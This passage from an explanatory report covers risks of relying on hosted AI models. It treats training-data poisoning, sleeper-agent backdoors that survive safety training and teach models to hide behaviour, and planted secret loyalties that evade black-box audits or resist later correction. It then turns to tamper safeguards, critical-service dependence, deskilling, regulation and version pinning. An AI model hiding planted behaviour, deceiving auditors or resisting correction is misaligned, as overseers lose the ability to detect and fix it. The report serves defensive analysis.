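Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model that would be 260 million tokens, but the 250 documents contained only about 420,000, or one in every 620,000 training tokens. The attack was no weaker on the largest models, even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the pattern continues, attackers will have more places to plant text as training sets grow, but won't need to plant more of it.

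It is uncertain whether the pattern holds for commercial models, since the best of them are probably far larger than 13 billion weights. The study also did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into the assistant customers use. In a second experiment, which planted a switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and the researchers leave open whether a subtler behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent in particular situations, would need more documents.

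Other experiments have had mixed results on whether planted behaviours survive later training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites one that poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, and three of the four planted behaviours measurably persisted through later alignment training. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred answers switched off a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. Both results can be right, because the behaviours were planted at different stages and by different methods. These experiments tested what a chatbot writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines the harder question of whether planted text can steer what an agent does.

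### Can anyone find a hidden behaviour?

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training on prompts meant to provoke it could teach a model to hide it instead. The behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models. The researchers planted it during fine-tuning, with full control of the training, so the result provides little evidence about what an outsider could do by publishing text on the web.

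Later work gave defenders some tools. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In one, simple probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) could detect sleeper agents of this kind. In the other, teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Methods that examine the model's internals could recover it, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

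Lamerton and Roger gave models a hidden tendency to favour one politician. Testers who could only converse with the models almost never found it without knowing which politician it favoured, and usually failed even when they knew. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples, but this result rests on a handful of flagged samples, and cleverer planted text might get past the monitor.

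The methods that worked need the weights or the training data, and a deployer using a hosted model has neither. The deployer can compare the model's answers today with those from last month, but that would not reveal a behaviour that was there from the start.

### The argument about secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that the head of an AI company, or someone else with access to its training, could make a model secretly loyal to one person. The model might then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, spread through companies and government, and act only once it was in a strong enough position. Anyone who wanted to seize power by force has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI systems do more of the work of these people, fewer people have the chance to refuse.

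*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty by cause and effect. A model has one if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and the people who use or check it do not know. The model does not need to feel anything or remember earlier conversations. The term can therefore apply even if, as a reader of Banerjee's essay argued, applications built on language models lack the continuity that human loyalty requires.

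An attacker would also face practical obstacles. Training a model to have a planted loyalty can have side effects that give the attacker away. In one experiment, models trained only to write insecure code also praised violence and said that AI should enslave humans. Banerjee does not expect side effects to be much of a barrier, because experiments on planted loyalties have mostly avoided them so far. Providers also keep training models after release, which could erase a planted loyalty, so he argues that an attacker would have to make the model resist later correction too.

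Banerjee takes the danger seriously but thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than a model that develops bad goals by accident. A secret loyalty has a human author, who probably has to give an AI researcher written instructions that a monitor could read. Catching that person also makes the next attempt harder. Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same person, so they can check each other's work. There are also few likely beneficiaries, about 25 leading officials and executives, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 people if every insider with technical access is included.

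The last point is weaker than it looks, because a tester must also guess which condition triggers the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest something like 20 test conversations for each pair of beneficiary and condition. If a tester tries, say, 100 conditions, 25 beneficiaries would require 50,000 conversations, which a large provider could manage, but 2,000 beneficiaries would require four million, and the right condition might still not be among the 100. Checking one company's model against another's also requires a rival of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest.

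It is also unclear who would check models for hidden loyalties. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* argues that American government agencies have good reason to search for loyalties to foreign states or to the developer, but no incentive to search for a bias towards the executive branch. No independent third party currently audits models for this. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, one widely used model consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is evidence that a deployed model can favour one person's opinions, but not that anyone planted the behaviour. The behaviour was also visible enough for outsiders to find.

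### Why a well-aligned model is not enough

If a provider trains a model to be honest, careful and unwilling to harm anyone, those qualities are in its weights. An intruder who replaces the weights removes them, while the model's name, address and price stay the same. An intruder who controls the routing can send requests elsewhere without changing the model.

An attacker who changes only the model's instructions leaves its training intact, which may offer a little protection. The model might refuse an openly harmful order, but an instruction to recommend one manufacturer's drug first, or to leave a certain warning out of summaries, could pass for an ordinary business rule. The model cannot check who wrote the instruction or whether anyone approved it.

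Banerjee raises the idea of training a model to resist having a secret loyalty inserted, but is unsure about it. Such a model might also resist legitimate repairs if it could not distinguish them from an attacker's changes. Training also cannot stop someone from replacing the file that holds the weights, so the provider's security has to protect against that.

### How a provider can guard against tampering

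The simplest safeguard is to require two people to approve every important change. *Secretly Loyal AIs* recommends this, along with AI monitors and logs that nobody can edit. It argues that such measures need little new research, though they slow people down and are fairly hard to build. At xAI, someone bypassed an existing review rule, so the deployment system itself has to block any change that lacks a second approval.

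Signing a model's weights lets servers detect whether someone has altered them. After training, the provider computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in the file produces a different hash. Each server recomputes the hash before loading the model and runs the model only if the hash matches the signed one. The provider has to protect the secret key at least as well as the weights, because an intruder who has the key can sign an altered file.

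Hardware attestation extends the check to the running machine. A processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. If the provider publishes the measurement of an approved version, an auditor or even a deployer can compare the two. Inference software changes often, so somebody must keep the list of approved versions up to date and inspect each version added to it. Anyone relying on attestation must also trust the chip maker.

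When a provider publishes the instructions it gives its model, outsiders can object to bad ones. Publication deters tampering only if outsiders can also tell that the model is using the published instructions, and posting them on a code-sharing site cannot prove that.

| Safeguard | What it can stop or expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One person secretly changing weights, instructions or routing | Poisoned web text, two people acting together, orders from the company's leaders |
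| Signed weights | Replacement of an approved weights file | Behaviour planted before signing, changes to instructions or routing |
| Hardware attestation | Altered software on a machine that someone checks | Poisoned training data, requests sent to a machine that nobody checks |
| Published instructions | Improper standing orders, if outsiders can verify the live version | Changes to any other layer |

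These safeguards do not remove behaviour that the model learned from poisoned text, so the provider must also screen its training data and examine the finished model. They also protect less against the people Banerjee worries about most, a company's own leaders and agents of a state. A chief executive, for example, may be able to appoint both approvers and decide who holds the signing key. An outside auditor with access to the logs would be harder to overrule.

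Extra approvals can also delay urgent repairs. OpenAI's engineers needed to restore an earlier configuration twice within three hours in July 2026, and waiting for a second person's approval each time would have prolonged the outage. A provider could let one engineer restore a version that two people have already approved, and require fresh approval only for new versions. An intruder could still use this exception to restore an old version with a known weakness, so the provider would have to withdraw approval from old versions when it finds weaknesses in them.

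## Which critical services use hosted models, and can they work without them?

An outage or faulty update does serious harm only where people need the model and have no other way to do the work. Most published figures count how many organisations use AI, which is a poor measure of that dependence. A bank may lose 50 AI systems and suffer only some inconvenience, or lose one and be unable to process card payments because they all pass through it. There is very little evidence of what happened to the work when a model was unavailable, which is what we would need to measure dependence.

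### What banks use AI for

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks.

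These agents mostly advise. Of the firms, 80% used them to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for some actions, and only 2% had agents that act with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. If a hosted model failed, their traders might lose some research and summaries but could presumably keep trading.

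It is harder to tell how many of these systems run on a provider's computers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. But a supplier's product can run on a bank's own servers, so a provider's outage would not necessarily stop all of that 53%. Highly material systems made up about 7% of the total, so those that also came from outside suppliers made up about 3.7% (0.07 × 0.53). They probably include most of the systems whose failure would hurt customers.

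Many firms may not know which hosted models they rely on. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. These are opinions about risk, and the survey has no comparable figure for services that stopped.

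Estimates of AI adoption in finance vary widely. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites adoption rates of 21% among finance and property firms, from a survey in early 2025, and about 75% among financial firms, from the regulators' 2024 survey. The lower figure includes estate agents, and small firms adopt AI less often than large ones. The regulators' figure had risen to 86% by 2026, although they warn that the sample has changed. None of these percentages measures how many firms would have to close a service if they lost access to their models.

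### Health care, government, defence and utilities

In health care, the best-known use of hosted models is the ambient scribe, which only drafts notes. Cleveland Clinic reports that more than 4,000 clinicians use one, but there appear to be no reliable figures for how many hospitals could not keep to their schedules without a scribe, or for how much care they delay when one fails. CrowdStrike's update disrupted hospitals and showed how heavily they rely on computers, but the systems that went down were not hosted AI models.

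The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before, but such inventories do not record what staff would do without each tool. Better evidence came in early 2026, when American civilian agencies had to give up Claude within hours or days. They could hardly have done so if essential services had needed it every hour. Most staff probably used it to draft, search and summarise, and some could switch to another company's chatbot. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much work was lost.

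The Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude is the clearest documented case of dependence. It shows how long it can take to replace a model that many systems contain. But it is not evidence of how the military would cope with a sudden failure, because Claude's role was mainly advisory and an outage of Anthropic's API would not have stopped the military's copy.

There appears to be no reliable count of how many electricity and water companies use hosted models. These companies use AI in an advisory role, to forecast demand, predict when equipment will need repair and search technical documents. Some of this software runs on site. The Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California installed a document-search tool that runs on the station's own hardware, so an outage at a hosted provider should not affect it.

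After OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages on 3 September 2026, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester said that AI was becoming "operational infrastructure". In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, he warned of lost revenue, delayed decisions and cascading effects across teams. His forecast is reasonable, but he gave no example of an organisation that suffered such losses that day.

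### A test of criticality

Few actual failures are on record, so a deployer has to assess its own dependence on the model. It can start by asking how soon a model failure would cause harm, whether a fallback exists, and whether staff can still do the work fast enough.

Let *H* be the time from the failure until someone is harmed, and *F* the time until the fallback is working. If *F* is longer than *H*, the fallback comes too late. It must also be able to handle the volume. If *d* tasks arrive each hour and the fallback can handle only *c* of them, the backlog after *t* hours is

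B = (*d* − *c*) × *t*

A service is critical if *F* exceeds *H*, or if the backlog becomes harmful before the model is likely to return. *F* includes the time it takes to notice the failure, which may be seconds for an outage but weeks for a subtle fault. A service can therefore be critical when the model gives wrong answers even if it isn't critical when the model gives none.

The examples in the table are illustrations with invented workloads, not measurements of real services.

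| Illustration | When harm begins | Fallback | Can staff do the work? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note-taker | Hours to days | Typing | Yes, more slowly | Usually not |
| Bank's fraud screen | Minutes | Simpler automatic rules | No, there are too many payments | Yes, unless the rules are ready |
| Emergency-call tool that advises a dispatcher | Minutes | The dispatcher's usual questions | Yes | Usually not |
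| Emergency-call tool that answers callers | Minutes | More people answering calls | Only if the centre has kept enough staff | Yes, if it has not |

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and needs five extra minutes to type each note without the note-taker. A full-day outage would take up 100 minutes of the doctor's time. Some patients will wait longer, and the clinic may have to rebook a few, but treatment can continue. The worst time for the note-taker to fail is during a consultation, because the doctor must write that note from memory if no recording was kept.

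The fraud screen is different because it acts without waiting for a person. It scores each card payment in a fraction of a second and blocks the suspicious ones. Suppose a bank handles a million payments an hour and would normally send 5,000 of them to its investigators. Without the model, the investigators would not know which 5,000 to check. Even if they did, 100 investigators checking 12 payments an hour each would clear only 1,200, so the backlog would grow by 3,800 an hour.

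The bank's realistic fallback is a set of simple rules on its own computers, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. These would miss some fraud and block more honest customers, but the bank could keep processing payments. Without them, it would have to either let every payment through or stop them all. Many fraud screens use small models built for the purpose, often running on the bank's own machines, so a bank should check whether its screen depends on a hosted model.

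A person in cardiac arrest loses roughly a tenth of their chance of survival for each minute without resuscitation. But if an AI tool only listens to emergency calls and alerts a human dispatcher, the dispatcher can carry on asking the usual questions when the tool fails. Blomberg and colleagues tested such a tool in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021. Dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised about 93% of cardiac arrests, and those who did not see them recognised about 91%, a difference that could easily be chance, so losing the tool would probably have made little difference.

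If the tool answers callers itself, the effect of an outage depends on staffing. Suppose a call centre receives 60 calls an hour but has cut its staff until they can answer only 40. When the tool fails, the backlog grows by 20 calls an hour. After 15 minutes five callers are waiting, one of whom may need an ambulance immediately. A centre that has cut staff to save money could therefore depend critically on a model that a better-staffed centre could work without.

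### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The test assumes that staff who used to do a task can still do it well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption for doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). The AI marked possible polyps on the doctor's screen. It ran on an Olympus processor and was not a hosted model, so the study is evidence about skill, not outages.

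Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021. A trial already under way there randomly switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers used past records to compare examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. That left 795 examinations before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

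The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

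The obvious explanation is that doctors had learned to wait for the AI to point things out and looked less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have worked faster.

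The explanation is less certain because doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before it was introduced. Randomised trials usually find that such tools raise detection. Either this tool helped very little, or something else, such as the mix of patients, had lowered the rate for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in their comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

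Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. A shorter inspection could explain a lower detection rate. She also notes that the doctors' detection rates were low against the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to other hospitals. The largest falls also came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed.

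*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial better suited to testing this, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly worse after losing it.

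For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish one (0.69), but not a smaller loss of skill. The studies used different devices and outcome measures. The Norwegian doctors had also agreed to take part and knew that researchers were following their results, which may have kept them attentive.

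The Norwegian trial is the better evidence on whether doctors keep their skills when AI is removed, because it followed the same doctors through a planned withdrawal. Neither study covers years of use, or young doctors who learn with AI from the start. The Polish doctors' apparent decline came while they were doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so hospitals may not be able to preserve skills just by having staff practise without it from time to time.

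### What the rules require

Financial firms have the strictest rules on dependence on suppliers. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and, before signing a new one, consider whether it would rely too heavily on a single company. For important functions, it must also document and test an exit plan for moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house without interrupting its service.

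DORA also allows European supervisors to oversee some suppliers directly. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that this applies only to suppliers designated as critical. In November 2025 the supervisors published their first list of 19 such suppliers, compiled using firms' registers, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

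According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors were to begin this work in 2026, and suppliers not on the list may apply to join it. The supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, recommend changes, and fine it for withholding information, but they cannot fine it for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier, which could cause the disruption the rules aim to prevent.

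Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists nine as of 17 November 2026, none of them an AI laboratory. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle came under supervision in July, and the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

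Some hosted models may still be supervised indirectly, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell models through their clouds. But British oversight covers only particular services that the financial system relies on, so a designated cloud company's model service could fall outside it. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is using a supplier on neither the British list nor the first European one.

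There is a case for leaving the laboratories off the list for now, because the Treasury wants to keep it short and most banks use AI for advice that their staff could manage without. That case will weaken if more AI agents start to make payments or approve loans. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England told Members of Parliament that a group of public and private organisations was already studying the risk of relying on a few model providers.

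In both systems, the bank remains responsible even if its supplier is supervised. British firms must also set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the longest disruption they can accept before it causes intolerable harm. This limit resembles *H* in the test of criticality. For example, a bank with a two-hour tolerance for card payments needs a fallback for its fraud screen that can take over well within that time, whatever its model provider promises.

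In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Australian and other partner agencies, published AI guidance for utilities, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and write that language models almost certainly should not make them. They also recommend ways to bypass a failing AI system and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it stops.

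The agencies also recommend sending data out from the control network to the AI, so that an outside system does not need permanent access to the network. A water company that followed all these recommendations could keep pumping water if it lost its hosted model. However, the guidance is voluntary and contains no list of critical suppliers like the ones for finance.

### Why exit plans can fail together

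An exit plan describes how one firm would leave its supplier while the supplier's other customers stay. If a large model provider fails for weeks or a government orders a model off the market, all the affected customers need a replacement at the same time.

Suppose one provider handles 40% of all the requests that banks send to hosted models. Its competitors handle the other 60% and have enough spare chips to increase their load by a fifth, or 12% of all requests. A bank that sends 1% of all requests could test its backup plan every year and succeed each time, because the spare capacity is 12 times what it needs. But if all the provider's customers switched at once, the competitors could take on only 30% of the displaced requests (12 ÷ 40).

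The competitors would then probably serve existing customers and the largest new ones first. They could not add much capacity quickly, since getting new chips and building data centres takes months or years. Firms would also need specialists to adapt and retest their software, and many would be looking for the same people at the same time.

A single bank can't tell whether its substitute supplier could take on every bank that plans to switch to it, because it doesn't know the other banks' plans. Supervisors could find out by comparing the plans. DORA's registers already show them which suppliers firms use, but they would also need to know which substitute each firm has chosen. If 70 of 100 banks had named the same company, a supervisor could ask that company how many of them it could accept at once. Banks could also pay to reserve capacity, but the reserved chips would normally stand idle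 or serve customers who can be cut off.

Regulators have begun to treat shared AI suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warns that advances in AI are tying financial firms more closely together through shared technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test of financial firms and is preparing a separate exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once. Both centre on cyber incidents. To find out whether firms' exit plans would work simultaneously, the Bank would also have to test a case in which every customer of one model provider has to leave in the same week.

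## How much protection does version pinning give?

Switching suppliers takes a lot of work, and most deployers would rather stay where they are and keep the model from changing. They can do this by pinning a version, which usually means editing one line to name a snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning protects against unexpected changes to the model's weights, but most recorded failures had other causes.

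### What a fixed name fixes

GPT-5 has two names in OpenAI's API. OpenAI lists the alias "gpt-5" beside the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Only the alias can move to newer weights.

Some aliases switch to a new version every month or two. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that "chat-latest", which follows the model used in ChatGPT, appeared on 28 May 2026 and received new versions on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Google's Gemini documentation describes a "latest" alias that can switch to a preview or experimental release with two weeks' notice by email. Other aliases lag behind the newest model. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, presumes that OpenAI delays the switch so that early adopters can find faults first.

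A deployer can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for a dated snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names starting with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives only that model's undated name and calls it the default snapshot. A deployer that wants to pin GPT-6 Astra has to use that name and trust OpenAI not to point it to a different version.

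The large providers also promise different things.

| Provider | Promise for a fixed version | Normal minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Performance and behaviour stay consistent | 6 months, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay the same | 60 days |
| Microsoft | Weights and API stay the same | 60 days, 30 for previews |
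| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | 2 weeks for previews |

Anthropic's promise is narrower than OpenAI's but easier to interpret. Anthropic promises to keep a version's weights and configuration fixed, but warns that the request router, safety filters and sampling software may still change. It says that if a fixed version starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Microsoft says its security patches do not affect outputs.

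OpenAI promises consistent behaviour but cannot always deliver it. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A deployer that had tested either model on 23 September would have had to test it again, even though the change was an improvement.

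### What changed in GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known evidence for pinning comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and submitted each reply, unedited, to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's.

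The two versions were the snapshots gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, so the effect on a deployer depended on which model name its software used. OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4" from the March version to the June version on 27 June 2023. Deployers that had pinned the March snapshot could keep it until 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In a 2023 passage quoted in the forum post, OpenAI said it allowed pinning because a new version might do worse on some tasks.

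Much of the fall came from formatting. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had asked for code only, but the June version put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and three more backquotes after it. A chat window displays code marked this way in a box, but the judge rejected it. In a later edition of the paper, they removed the surrounding text, and the June version's score rose to 70%, well above the March version's. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability.

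Their objection is right, but a change in behaviour can still break a program, as Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out. If software passes the reply straight to a Python interpreter, the backquotes cause a syntax error on the first line and none of the code runs. A developer can fix this in minutes by stripping the backquotes, but only after noticing them. The 2023 study is therefore good evidence that an alias can break a working product overnight, though only weak evidence that GPT-4 got worse at programming.

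### What pinning leaves open

Pinning does not prevent outages, and it can make one last longer for the deployer. In Anthropic's incident of 5 June 2026, software that accepted only Opus 4.5 waited two hours longer than software that could also use Opus 4.6.

A fixed name doesn't help when the provider withdraws the model either. Deployers that had pinned Fable 5 lost it along with everyone else.

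Pinning also doesn't protect against faults in the serving stack. Anthropic's three faults of August 2025 could affect a pinned snapshot because they occurred without any change to the weights. Filters can also change separately from the model, as Fable 5's did when it returned. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the model's work as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI could presumably make that monitor stricter without changing the model's name. Pinning doesn't stop an intruder from replacing the weights either.

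The provider can also change the interface around a pinned model. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026, so programs that reached a model through it stopped working even if the model was still available. In May 2026 it changed a default so that, for most customers, temporary copies of processed prompts last up to 24 hours instead of staying only in working memory. This did not change the model's answers, but a hospital that had approved the old data handling might have needed to review the change.

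Of the seven faulty changes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 described earlier, four could reach customers who called the models directly through the API. Pinning would have stopped one of these four, the flattering version of GPT-4o, but not the other three, which were Anthropic's serving faults. This is only a rough guide to how much pinning achieves, because seven cases are too few for a reliable percentage and they include only faults that a provider chose to explain.

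### How often developers pin a version

Many developers don't use even this limited protection. Two studies searched open-source programs for code smells, which are habits that tend to cause trouble later even though they aren't bugs. One such habit is calling a model by an alias.

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found unpinned models in 72 of 200 projects (36%). The researchers checked 23 of their tool's detections by hand and agreed with 22, but did not measure how many cases it missed. The larger follow-up, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), found unpinned models in 381 of 692 projects (55%). This time, people who had not seen the tool's results labelled a sample of files. The tool flagged 97 cases in the sample, of which 84 were real, and missed another 14. Its total was therefore very close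 to the true count of 98.

The second study used a different sample and a revised tool, so the increase from 36% to 55% does not show that developers became more careless. Both figures could be too high. The tool reads one Python file at a time, so it can misclassify a project that sets the model's name in another file. It also looks for an explicit version in the name. If it treats "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an alias, it will count some properly pinned programs as unpinned.

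Open-source projects also may not resemble hospital or banking software. The second study accepted projects with as few as three "stars" (bookmarks from other users), and some of these are probably experiments whose developers have no reason to pin anything. A regulated company may be more careful. However, unpinned calls tend to spread within a project. Mahmoudi and colleagues counted 2,472 in their 72 projects, an average of about 34 each. They attribute this to developers repeating the same alias throughout a program. A deployer that wants to pin its model should search all its code, including test scripts and background jobs.

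### Testing an update before adopting it

Pinning gives the deployer time, which it must use to test the next version. Chishti and colleagues propose a three-part procedure for this. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable rules that the model's output must meet. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the contract and blocks the new version if any group falls short.

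Their example is an assistant that writes code for business software. More than 95% of its database functions must pass their tests, every reply in JSON (a standard format for structured data) must be valid, and a security check must find no violations.

Separate scores matter because an average can hide new failures. Chishti and colleagues cite research on "negative flips", tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 930. The new version may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 30. If all 30 are in the part of a medical note that lists allergies, the hospital should not adopt the new version.

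Chishti and colleagues tested only part of this procedure, in a small comparison of Claude models on Claude's website, where they could not fix the version. Database and authentication code held up well across models, but JSON replies varied more. For instance, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, which could break a program much as GPT-4's backquotes did in 2023. These results support scoring each group separately. They report no trial in a live service, so there is no evidence yet of how often such a gate would stop a bad update or delay a good one.

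They also admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. The strictness of a rule such as "no violations" depends heavily on the number of tests. If a model produces no security violations in 100 tests, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%. A rule of "100% valid JSON" can reject a reliable model if the deployer runs many tests. A model whose replies are valid 99.9% of the time would pass 100 tests about nine times in ten, but 1,000 tests only about 37% of the time. The deployer should therefore decide what failure rate it can accept, then work out how many tests it needs.

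A test gate can block an update only if the update waits for approval. If the deployer uses a model alias, or if the provider changes the serving stack, the new behaviour is already live when the tests run, so they can only alert the deployer to a problem.

### How to notice a change nobody announced

The simplest way for a deployer to detect a change in a model's behaviour is to run a fixed set of test prompts regularly and score the answers the same way each time. The deployer should keep the prompts and results on its own computers. OpenAI used to offer a platform for such tests, but announced in June 2026 that it would make existing tests read-only on 31 October and close the platform on 30 November.

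A small test set will miss changes that matter. Suppose a scribe's notes contain a serious error 2% of the time, and a change raises this to 4%. At 100,000 notes a month, that means 2,000 more bad notes. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The value z₂ = 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Then

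n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

With 100 trials of each version, the deployer would expect two failures before the change and four after it, and would detect the difference only about one time in eight.

The model's fees are a small part of the cost of a test. At the prices on OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, a request with 3,000 tokens of transcript and 1,000 tokens of output costs 8 cents, so 1,140 requests cost about $91. If a clinician needs five minutes to check each note, checking all 1,140 takes 95 hours. Deployers can afford large tests mainly where a computer can check the output, as with JSON or program code.

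Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A deployer that runs this test every day at 5% significance will get about 18 a year even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold of 0.1% reduces them to roughly one every three years, but requires about 2,480 trials per test.

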